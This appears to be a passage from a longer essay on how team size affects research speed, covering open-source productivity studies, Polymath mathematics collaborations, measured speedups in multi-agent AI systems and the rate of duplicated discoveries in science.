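Open-source programmers leave a public record of every change they make, called a commit. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, used these records to study 164 projects and found that output grew faster than the number of active developers. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 projects and reported the opposite. Maillart and Sornette (2016) compared the two studies in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, and most of what follows about Scholtes and colleagues comes from this reply by their opponents.

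| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 134 with fewer than 50 developers, 30 with more | Popular projects with at least 50 active developers |
| Who counts | Anyone who made a commit in the same five days | Anyone who made a commit in the last 295 days |
| Output | Number of commits | Number of commits, or amount of text changed |
| Finding | Total output grows as the number of developers to the power 4/3 | Output per team member falls as team size to the power −0.75 (commits) or −0.86 (text) |
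| Effect of doubling the number of people | 2.5 times the output | 1.2 or 1.1 times the output |

Much of the disagreement comes from who counts as a team member. Suppose a project has ten regular developers, and 90 other people each fix one small thing over a year. Scholtes and colleagues would still count most of those 90 as team members months after their fixes, while Sornette and colleagues would count each of them only during the five-day period in which they contributed.

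In the shorter window, output could rise faster than the number of developers even if none of them helped the others, because more developers may be active before a release and each may make more commits. Commits are also an uncertain measure of progress. Sornette and colleagues give debugging as an example of one commit triggering another, but a mistake and a colleague's fix for it add two commits and perhaps no progress.

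Sornette and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't require teamwork. A few developers make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers with more than r commits falls as r to the power −μ, with μ below 1, total output should grow as the number of developers to the power 1/μ. For the Apache web server, μ is about 0.92, which gives an exponent of about 1.1. The measured exponent was 1.5, so unusually productive developers can't fully explain the growth.

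Differences in project size explain some of the disagreement between these findings. Sornette and colleagues' exponent fell to around 1 or less once more than 30 to 50 developers were active at the same time. Maillart and Sornette therefore accept that Scholtes and colleagues may be right about large projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) cites another study in which the faster-than-proportional growth began to weaken beyond ten team members. It also cites evidence that projects are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and others contribute occasionally.

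### Team size and the kind of work

Large and small teams may also produce different kinds of results. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that small teams tended to disrupt science and technology with new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams.

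Their disruption measure depends on how later papers cite a paper. The paper seems to have replaced earlier work if later papers cite it but not its references, and to have built on earlier work if they cite both. The score is the number of later papers that cite only the paper minus the number that cite both, divided by the number that cite the paper, its references or both. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

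Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in 2024 that this score is biased. Reference lists have become longer over the decades, which pushes scores toward zero. Teams have grown over the same period, so disruption could appear to fall with team size even if team size had no effect on it. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper whose references are missing from the database can mistakenly get the highest possible score. They were criticizing a later study of whether science as a whole is becoming less disruptive, but the same error could affect comparisons of team size if small teams' papers are missing their references more often.

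If Wu and colleagues are right, a field that moved its researchers into larger teams might do more to develop existing ideas and produce fewer new ones. Counting papers wouldn't reveal that change. The finding doesn't show whether a large team would reach a given idea sooner.

### The Polymath projects

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on a blog whether large numbers of people could do mathematics together. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes his proposal as having many people make small contributions in a public forum, instead of a few mathematicians working privately. Participants in the first project looked for an elementary proof of a special case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result related to multidimensional tic-tac-toe. Gowers and Michael Nielsen later reported that 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments in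 37 days, by which time Gowers considered the problem solved.

The rules prevented some of the parallel work the group could have done. According to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012), they discouraged participants from working extensively alone without reporting their progress. The organizers wanted a rapid exchange of ideas rather than separate subtasks. Contributions were still very uneven. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), a statistical analysis of the Polymath projects, found that a small elite was especially productive and that occasional participants raised the elite's output.

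*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) reports that 27 participants together solved an International Mathematical Olympiad problem in 74 minutes, using 174 comments. About 23% of the comments were mainly for cross-referencing, clarification or socializing. Olympiad contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, an average of 90 minutes each. Most contestants fail on the harder problems, so the group was more reliable than a typical contestant, but it was probably nowhere near 27 times as fast as one who succeeded.

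Several other Polymath projects stalled when their first ideas ran into obstacles and participants lost interest. The project on gaps between primes went better, partly because its participants could improve separate parts of a known argument. In 2013, Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. The group reduced this number to 4,680. James Maynard then independently reduced it to 600 with a different method, and the group used his idea to reach 246. Many people could share the work of improving the number, but a large part of the progress depended on one person's new approach.

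*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a collaboration whose task was much easier to divide. Its participants determined which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others, about 22 million questions. Each person could work on a few questions with one technique, without understanding anyone else's contribution, and the proof checker Lean caught mistakes. The organizers contrast this with most mathematics, where a project has a few extremely hard problems and partial progress is difficult to use.

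### Why a serial fraction is hard to extract

Estimating a serial fraction requires knowing how long a job takes one worker and how long it takes several. The room-assignment experiment comes closest to providing both times. If one person needed six minutes for the hardest task and a group of three needed five, the speedup would be 1.2, and Amdahl's formula would give a serial fraction of 75% of the one-person run. But the group's five minutes would include chatting and reaching agreement, which a person working alone doesn't have to do, so the 75% would exaggerate how much of the thinking had to happen in sequence.

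The open-source figures are even less suitable. If two developers produce 2.5 times as much as one, Amdahl's formula gives a serial fraction of −20%, which is impossible, so the comparison must involve different people or different work. Scholtes and colleagues' figures don't give a serial fraction either, because inactive members and coordination can reduce output per person even when the work itself divides perfectly.

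These studies suggest that the structure of the task matters more than the number of people. A large group can divide up millions of separate algebra questions, but three people may gain little by working together on a puzzle that takes a few minutes. To measure the serial part of a task, researchers would need to give the same task to teams of several sizes, as Mieczkowski and colleagues have done with language models. Recruiting people for this is expensive because they remember a problem after solving it, so every trial needs a new team of similar ability.

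## Measured speedups in teams of AI agents

A language model starts each run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can give the same task to teams of several sizes as often as their budget allows. A larger team may finish sooner, produce better work or use less computation. A gain in one often comes with a loss in another, and many experiments measure only one of the three.

### A direct test of Amdahl's law

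Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents twenty subtasks, each a short Python function. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The three projects were a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a drawing program, and each came in three versions. Some of the functions formed a chain, and an agent couldn't start a function in the chain until the previous one was finished.

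| Version | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Limit if the chain overlaps with other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Amdahl's limits here are for work that is 90%, 50% and 20% parallel. The last column is based on work and span instead, assuming that every function takes equally long. The teams therefore fell further short of what was possible than a comparison with Amdahl's formula suggests.

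In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the work began and gave each chain to a single agent. As expected, the more parallel versions had larger speedups. The typical speedup was 2.19 for the highly parallel version, and the average was 1.13 for the highly serial one. On the highly parallel version, the Claude teams weren't significantly below Amdahl's limit, while the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams were. Across all versions and models, the median speedup was 1.36. These figures exclude the work of planning and dividing a project.

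In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and discussed who should do what. The median speedup fell to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent working alone. The drop was largest on the highly parallel version, where a team had the most to gain. Even 0.88 may be too high, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit a limit on the number of rounds, 91 times in total, and left out those that never finished.

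Many of the losses came from conflicts in which agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files their teammates had written, or tried to write a function before the one it depended on. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. Two described it as rounding to two decimal places or left the details open, and the third planned to round to three decimal places. Self-organizing teams had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work.

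Self-organizing teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. Agents with nothing to do still sent messages. In one run of a mixed project, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. In many of these, agents congratulated a teammate or said they were still idle.

Teams did cope better with slow agents when members chose their own work. All the agents had to finish a round before the next one began, and an agent with assigned work couldn't hand it to a faster one. The slowest agent held up the others by a median of 2.64 seconds per round when work was assigned and 1.42 seconds when agents chose it. This saving was much too small to make up for the conflicts.

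### Quality on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured quality instead of time. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each configuration had the same computing budget, which team members had to divide among themselves.

The teams differed in how their members communicated. Independent agents worked separately, and the system combined their results at the end. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigned the work and assembled the answers. Members of a decentralized team communicated directly with one another. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let its members communicate directly.

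Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, in relative terms. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for general readers, explains that different agents can examine a company's revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. Decentralized teams gained 9.2% on web research. On a planning task in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

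The large loss on planning probably comes in part from dividing a fixed token budget, since messages used up tokens that a single agent could have spent on the plan. The loss doesn't mean that the teams were slow. It might be smaller with a larger budget, though the experiment didn't test this.

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, because a centralized team's coordinator caught some errors before they reached the final answer. The coordinator is also a serial step that all the agents' work has to pass through, so checking for errors this way may slow the team down.

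Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks that a single agent got right more than 45% of the time. As AI models improve, single agents will exceed that rate on more tasks, although people may also give teams harder tasks. A statistical model fitted to these results picked the best kind of team for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, accounting for only about 37% of their variation.

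### When parallel work is worth the overhead

A single agent that has planned a project already knows which names, formats and assumptions to use. If it hands the parts to other agents, each of them has to work this out again, which Lin and colleagues call the re-exploration cost. The finished parts may then contradict one another, and fixing them is the alignment cost. Running a group of subtasks in parallel saves time only if

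longest subtask + re-exploration cost + alignment cost < sum of all the subtasks

Their scheduler, SquidAgent, applies this test to each group of subtasks that are ready at the same time. It measures in output tokens because the language model predicted time poorly. Across 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time.

SquidAgent also reduces both costs. Each worker starts from a copy of the planner's conversation, which includes the plan and the reasons behind it, so the scheduler treats the re-exploration cost as roughly zero. Before the workers start, the planner writes shared rules for things like notation and file formats, and the predicted length of those rules serves as the alignment cost.

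Because predictions can be wrong, the scheduler runs a group of subtasks in parallel only if their predicted total token count is at least 1.9 times the count for the shared rules plus the longest subtask. Suppose four subtasks need 3,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens. If the shared rules take 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 8,000 to 4,000, or 2, and the subtasks run in parallel. If the rules take 2,000 tokens, the ratio is 8,000 to 5,000, or 1.6, and one agent does all four in turn.

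Lin and colleagues compared SquidAgent with Claude Code, a single coding agent, using the same model for both. On nine projects, including games, an online shop and a mathematics tutorial, SquidAgent was 2.6 times as fast on average. Another language model graded the quality of the results, and the scores were almost the same, 98.2% and 97.1%. Of six other multi-step or multi-agent systems, only one produced finished text and code faster than Claude Code, and only slightly. The slower systems included Flow, even though it runs its workers in parallel.

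Removing parts of SquidAgent on four of the projects reduced its output per second. Output fell by 32% when every eligible group ran in parallel, by 28% when workers didn't inherit the planner's conversation, and by 24% without the shared rules. One project had six chapters followed by four appendices full of cross-references. Writing the appendices in parallel gave 34–41 words per second for the whole project, compared with 45–51 when writing them one after another. The 1.9 threshold came from this project, so the method may look slightly better there than it would on a new one. The token estimates also ignore time spent running programs or waiting for outside services, which can be most of the total in experimental research.

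Other systems leave the decision to a trained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained it to direct a swarm of subagents. The model earned a reward for completing the task, plus smaller ones for real speedup over serial work and for having every subagent finish. The developers gradually reduced the smaller rewards to zero so that the model wouldn't learn to launch subagents just to earn those rewards. They haven't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

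The number of subagents running at once is a poor measure of such a system. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead counts critical steps, which are the main agent's own steps plus, for each batch of subagents, the steps of the one that takes longest. Suppose the main agent takes 5 steps and launches one batch of three subagents that take 4, 6 and 20. The total is 35 steps, but only 25 are critical, so the idealized speedup (total steps divided by critical steps) is 1.4. If two more subagents in the batch repeat the 20-step subagent's work, the total rises to 75 and the idealized speedup to 3, but the answer arrives no sooner, so a high ratio can be a sign of waste.

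In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more of its work in parallel than any other model but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly less in parallel.

### More workers on research problems

In research tasks, unlike the coding projects, nobody knows beforehand which attempts will succeed. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of all the results so far and gives each worker a different experiment. The workers start every trial with a fresh, short context. A separate program stores the results and the best solutions.

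The system was run on five tasks with 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers. One task was to rewrite a small program to run in fewer processor cycles. The other four were large programming jobs, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language. The number of tokens for each task stayed the same regardless of how many workers there were.

| Workers | Cycles (lower is better) | Hours | Average score on four programming jobs | Average hours per job |
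|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 41.2 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 44.5 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 46.1 | 8.5 |

On the first task, fifteen workers reached practically the same result as one worker 6.6 times faster, using the same number of tokens. Solving Amdahl's formula for each team size gives serial fractions of roughly 5–10% of the one-worker run, both for this task and for the programming jobs. That would limit the speedup to about 10 to 20 times. The serial fraction doesn't rise steadily with the number of workers, so coordination doesn't seem to have become more of a problem as teams grew.

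These times show how quickly each team used up its tokens. They also show the time to a given result only if the teams' results are equally good, which they weren't on the programming jobs. Scores on one job were 14.8 with one worker, 45.2 with three, 18.1 with seven and 38.1 with fifteen. Most of the figures come from single runs, so much of this variation could be due to chance.

Larger teams also took longer to show a benefit. After a quarter of the tokens, the program written by seven workers still needed 1,488 cycles, compared with 1,151 for a single worker, so stopping the experiment then would have made extra workers look very harmful. When more workers share a fixed budget, each can make fewer successive improvements.

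The speedups were smaller when agents had to run experiments on physical robots. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), each agent had its own robot, wrote and tested control programs, and copied good ideas from the other agents. Going from one agent and robot to eight of each cut the time to master pushing a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two, a speedup of 2.5. The time to master inserting pins into holes fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

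If serial work alone limited the speedup to 2.5, it would make up about 31% of the one-robot run. But agents in larger groups spent more of their time summarizing one another's work and less operating their robots, so part of that 31% is coordination rather than serial work.

Agents that share equipment may save no time by working in parallel. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), three agents independently proposed changes to a program that trains a small language model, and a coordinator then tried to combine the successful ones. All the training runs had to take turns on a single graphics processor. The group improved faster per round than a single agent, but each round could include four training runs instead of one, so its advantage would be smaller if measured in training time.

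### Sharing findings or working alone

Agents working on the same problem can work separately or share what they learn. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with teams of four agents that tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. The table gives the running time, in milliseconds, of each team's best program for two of the models and tasks.

| Team of four | GPT-6 Astra, task L3P10 | GPT-5.6 Luna, task L1P63 |
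|---|---|---|
| Working independently | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Sharing findings | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| Sharing findings, with different roles | 6.4 | 10.5 |

Sharing alone helped in five of the seven cases where all the teams produced a working program, and made the result worse in the other two. Giving the agents different roles as well produced the best program every time, 1.9% to 27.5% faster than the one from independent agents. Sharing may have drawn agents toward the same ideas, and the roles may have counteracted this, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how varied the ideas were. They also don't report how much results vary between runs.

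Sharing made a much larger difference in a physics experiment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied fractional quantum Hall states in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*. In these states, a material's electrons act collectively in unusual ways. The states usually survive only at extremely low temperatures because the energy gap that protects them is small. Swarms of up to 48 agents searched for theoretical models with a larger gap, posting ideas and results on a common message board while a program checked each candidate.

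The strongest swarms increased the gap 10.8-fold from one starting model and 16.3-fold from another. Six agents working alone on the first model increased it between 1.1-fold and 3.2-fold. Three of six agents working alone on the second model found nothing that passed the checks, and the best of the others increased the gap 11.5-fold.

A swarm of 18 agents reached its best result on the first model through a sequence of dependent steps made by different agents. One agent found a 1.3-fold gain by changing the amplitude of the electrons' wavefunctions. Another raised the gain to 2.4-fold by adding certain changes of phase. A third combined pieces found by six agents and, in several steps, reached 10.56-fold. Large gains required changing amplitude and phase together, which the swarm's agents did in 45% of their requests and isolated agents did in fewer than 1%.

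Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the advantage didn't come from a larger token budget, since each agent in a swarm used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. But 18 agents can easily use more tokens in total than one agent, even if each uses less. A fairer test would give 18 isolated agents the same total budget as the swarm and take their best result. The gap between 3.2 and 10.8 is large enough that sharing probably had a large effect, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of using more agents.

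Giving each agent more information doesn't always help. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues let every worker read the full record of experiments and the other workers' latest solutions, the final program took 1,336 cycles instead of about 1,112. That was a single run, but full sharing also did worse in shorter repeated tests. Their workers did best when the Advisor chose what to pass on. In CORAL, another system they tested, two agents with the same starting point both built the same feature. Their work overlapped once more on the following feature, although one of them had left a note to reserve it.

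### What the extra agents cost

In the highly serial coding projects, Mieczkowski and colleagues' assigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, for a speedup of 1.13. In self-organizing teams, adding agents increased token use but not speedup. Xiao and colleagues found that adding agents increased total token use faster than it reduced the time needed to produce a working robot program. The increase in token use was especially large from four agents to eight.

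Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development projects. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they call the empirical optimum. But total token use rose with every increase in team size. If eight agents each use half as many tokens as one agent working alone, the project still uses four times as many tokens. This part of the study didn't measure time, so it doesn't show which team size would finish first.

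The stateless system is an exception, because its fifteen workers saved time on the first task without using more tokens. Zhang, Ji and colleagues fixed the token budget in advance, but the extra workers could still have wasted it and produced a worse program. The Advisor, which coordinated the workers, used less than 0.6% of the tokens in the runs they analyzed, compared with 8–11% for coordination in a rival system whose coordinator carried a long conversation from one decision to the next.

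### Growing populations on one problem

In July 2026, Trammell proposed a more direct experiment that would measure how much progress increasingly large populations of AI agents make on the same research problem in a fixed time. Holding the time fixed matters because adding researchers to a field doesn't require giving each of them less time to think.

The physics swarms resemble this experiment, but the main comparison is between swarms and isolated agents, not between populations of many sizes given equal time. Zhou and colleagues also come close to it, by giving each member of a team the same hour that a single agent had. With GPT-6 Astra, the team's programs ran 8.59 times as fast as the originals on average, compared with 6.28 times for the single agent's. The team also had a leader and specialized roles, so the gain isn't due only to its size.

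The stateless system's results also allow a rough fixed-time comparison. Three workers averaged a score of 33.7 on the four programming jobs after an average of 7.4 hours. Fifteen workers averaged 46.1 after 8.5 hours and used four times as many tokens. For a single worker, the nearest available figure is 37.2 after 18 hours. More workers seem to have produced better results in a given time, but five times as many workers raised the score by only about 37%. This doesn't mean that most of the extra work was wasted, because a score doesn't measure labor, and the last few points on a job may be much harder to earn than the first.

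A convincing version of the experiment would need several runs at each population size, and Zhang, Ji and colleagues put the cost of one long run at hundreds to thousands of dollars. It would also need a problem that stays hard. On a popular test, packing 26 circles into a space, four systems reached almost identical scores within five million tokens, so a larger population would have had nothing left to gain. Finally, all these research tasks have a program or a robot that can score an attempt quickly. If answers took months to check, agents would spend much more of their time waiting, however many there were.

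## What simultaneous discovery says about wasted research

Even AI agents on the same team sometimes duplicate each other's work. Separate research groups find this harder to avoid because they often keep their work private until they publish. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Sociologists call these cases multiple discoveries, or multiples. If multiples are common, researchers working in parallel spend part of their time repeating one another, and adding researchers will increase the repetition.

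### The lists of multiples

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

Robert Merton, who studied 264 multiples with Elinor Barber, argued in 1961 that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries need explaining. He thought many apparent single discoveries would have been multiples if a second researcher hadn't read the first one's paper and stopped. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.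 The legal scholar Mark Lemley extended the argument to technology in 2012, claiming that almost every major invention came from two or more teams at nearly the same time.

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of simultaneous discoveries don't start from a full set of discoveries, so they show that duplication happens but not how often.

### Price's apples

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model of simultaneous discovery in which a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. The chance that everyone misses a particular apple is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the group picks about 632 apples and leaves 368 on the tree. About 37% of the thousand reaches therefore duplicate someone else's.

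With m seekers per idea, the share of ideas found is 1 − e^(−m), and the share of effort duplicated is 1 − (1 − e^(−m))/m.

| Seekers per idea | Share of ideas found | Share of effort duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 21% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 2 | 86% | 57% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 90% |

Going from one seeker per idea to ten produces only about 1.6 times as many discoveries. Growth models represent this kind of loss with the duplication exponent, λ.

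The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the chance model in 1979 with a list of 579 multiples. Of these, 449 had two discoverers (individuals or groups), 104 had three, and 26 had more than three. These counts fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that Price's apple pickers would produce, with a mean of about 0.8 discoverers per idea. At that mean, 45% of possible discoveries go unmade, 36% are made once and 19% are made more than once.

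This is a problem for the claim that discoveries are inevitable. If nearly every idea were bound to be discovered, the mean would be much higher. At a mean of five, ideas discovered five times would be about twice as common as those discovered twice. But Simonton's list contained no ideas discovered only once or never, so the 45% and 36% depend on the assumption that every idea is equally likely to be found.

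### What the lists get wrong

Some of the listed pairs may not have been the same finding, in which case the later work wasn't wasted. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many supposed duplicates shared little more than a general name. In 1978 the historian Edward Constant showed that steam turbines often counted as the same invention differed substantially in design. Critics also attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

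The lists omit other duplicates. A researcher who sees a rival's paper may abandon the project and leave no trace. The lists also omit failures. If ten groups try the same unworkable idea and none publishes the result, nine have repeated work that the first could have spared them by publishing.

### How often researchers get scooped

Structural biology is an unusually good field for measuring duplication because each project has a well-defined goal, to find the three-dimensional shape of a molecule. Scientists upload their results to an archive called the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months until publication. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) looked for cases where a second team uploaded the same structure before the first team's version became public. It found 1,611 of these races, involving 3,279 of the 67,297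 projects between 1999 and 2017, or about 5%.

One project in each race would have been enough, so 1,668 projects, or 2.5% of the total, were duplicates. That share is far below Price's 37%, but it includes only races in which both teams finished before either result was public.

Clancy collected estimates from other fields. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 and asked whether anyone had anticipated their current research. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms that several papers on evolutionary medicine introduced in the same year. Clancy also used records of patent interferences, which were proceedings to decide which of two applicants had invented something first.

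| Field | What counts as duplication | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, 1966 | Somebody else has already published the result of a current project | 1.2% of respondents |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Two teams finish the same structure before either is public | 5% of projects |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduce the same lasting term in one year | 5.6% of terms |
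| US patents, 1998–2014 | An interference decision | 0.02% of patents |

If Hagstrom's respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being scooped over a whole project was about 2.5%. A scientist who takes that risk 40 times has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once, close to the 63% of Hagstrom's respondents who said they had been. The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, since some of the papers that shared a new term may also have shared an author. The patent figure is probably too low as a measure of duplicated effort, because it leaves out anyone who gave up before applying.

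Michaël Bikard found many more examples by looking for pairs of papers that later authors often cite in the same parentheses. His search produced 10,927 pairs, many published back to back in the same issue of a journal. The pairs are useful for studying how scientists share credit, but they don't give a rate of duplication, because the method works only for papers with enough citations and it is unclear how many papers qualify.

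### Crowded and neglected problems

No single average number of seekers per idea fits both the lists of multiple discoveries and the modern duplication rates. In Price's model, a 2.5% duplication rate corresponds to an average of 0.05 seekers per idea. At that average, discoveries made three times should be about one sixtieth as common as those made twice, but Simonton counted nearly one discovery made three times for every four made twice.

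The likely explanation is that a few ideas attract many researchers and most attract hardly any. Famous discoveries come from the crowded problems and are more likely to appear on a list. Clancy reports that in an earlier draft of Hill and Stein's study, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In related work, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

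Clancy used these rates to estimate how long the world would wait if the first discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing an idea each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67%. For an important idea with a 10% chance each year, that falls to 12%. These figures are correct only if the yearly chance stays constant, and it may change as related discoveries accumulate.

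How much effort a field wastes by adding researchers therefore depends on which problems they work on. They may mostly repeat one another if they all join the most popular problems, but if they spread out over neglected ones, they can do a lot of work before duplicating somebody else's.

### What the second team loses and what everyone else gains

Scientists lose less by being scooped than many of them fear. Hill and Stein found that a scooped paper receives 21% fewer citations than it otherwise would, which leaves it with about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. It is also nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the field's top ten journals. About 85% of scooped projects are still published. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed expected to lose 59% of citations and estimated the risk of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the actual risk was about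 3%.

Reputation also affects each laboratory's share of the credit. A well-known laboratory that beats a little-known one gets 65% of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that beats a well-known one gets only 46%.

These losses fall on the scientists, and the loss to science may be smaller. In an experimental field, a second team's result helps confirm the first. Teams scooped early can also change direction. Hill and Stein found that teams scooped after collecting their data but before uploading a structure tended to add further structures and more analysis of what the protein does. They took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams scooped later, but part of their work was new.

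Duplication can also bring a result sooner. Suppose a project is equally likely to take any team two, four or six years, or four on average. If two teams work on it independently, the first to finish will take 3.1 years on average. That is a speedup of 1.3 for twice the labor, which might be worthwhile for a vaccine but not for a minor theorem.

Competition may also make people work faster and lower the quality of their work. Hill and Stein predicted in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects would attract the most competitors and therefore be the most rushed. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their structures two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins, and that their work was of significantly lower quality. Stein (2021) reports that the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing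 first, which supports the idea that competition causes the rush.

A second team also reduces the risk of failure. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of failing, all three will fail only 12.5% of the time. But extra teams don't help if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

### Whether AI copies would repeat one another more

That last problem could be serious for copies of a single AI model. Trammell argues that a hundred copies as clever as Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because the copies would have such similar biases.

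Language models often repeat themselves. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model produce 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. In Price's terms, this resembles 20 seekers for every idea, with 95% of the effort duplicated.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, most answers were variations on time as a river or a weaver. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models, and the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. Models also share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models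 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Metaphors and test questions are only a rough guide to research, where experimental results can lead two copies in different directions. The physics experiment described earlier is closer to research. In it, the agents working alone almost never tried the combination of changes that produced the largest gains, so they mostly neglected the same promising approach.

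Groups of people who lose contact tend to drift apart. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger in which the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. The statistician Persi Diaconis, stuck on a problem for 20 years, found after the Cold War that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Isolated copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits, so isolation alone may not make their work diverge in this way.

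On the other hand, copies can avoid repetition in ways that people can't. They can share code and experiment logs, including records of failures, as soon as these exist. A coordinator can also assign every worker a different task, as the Advisor did in the stateless system. In Price's orchard, this would mean giving each person the number of an apple, so that a thousand people would pick a thousand different apples.

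But a coordinator can assign only the ideas it has. If a model can think of just 200 approaches to a problem, then even with perfect record-keeping, the other 3,800 workers will learn only that their ideas are taken and will have nothing new to try. Different roles, training or source material could produce more ideas. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain.

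Competing companies also have reasons not to share their records. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms whose similar AI tools steer them toward the same research. When AI does every task, firms in the model stop combining ideas from different fields. This result largely follows from an assumption, because the formula for AI's power in research multiplies by the share of tasks left to humans, so AI's power falls to zero when that share does. The model shows what would follow if AI research depended on human variety, but provides no evidence that it does.

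### The disputed enzyme discovery

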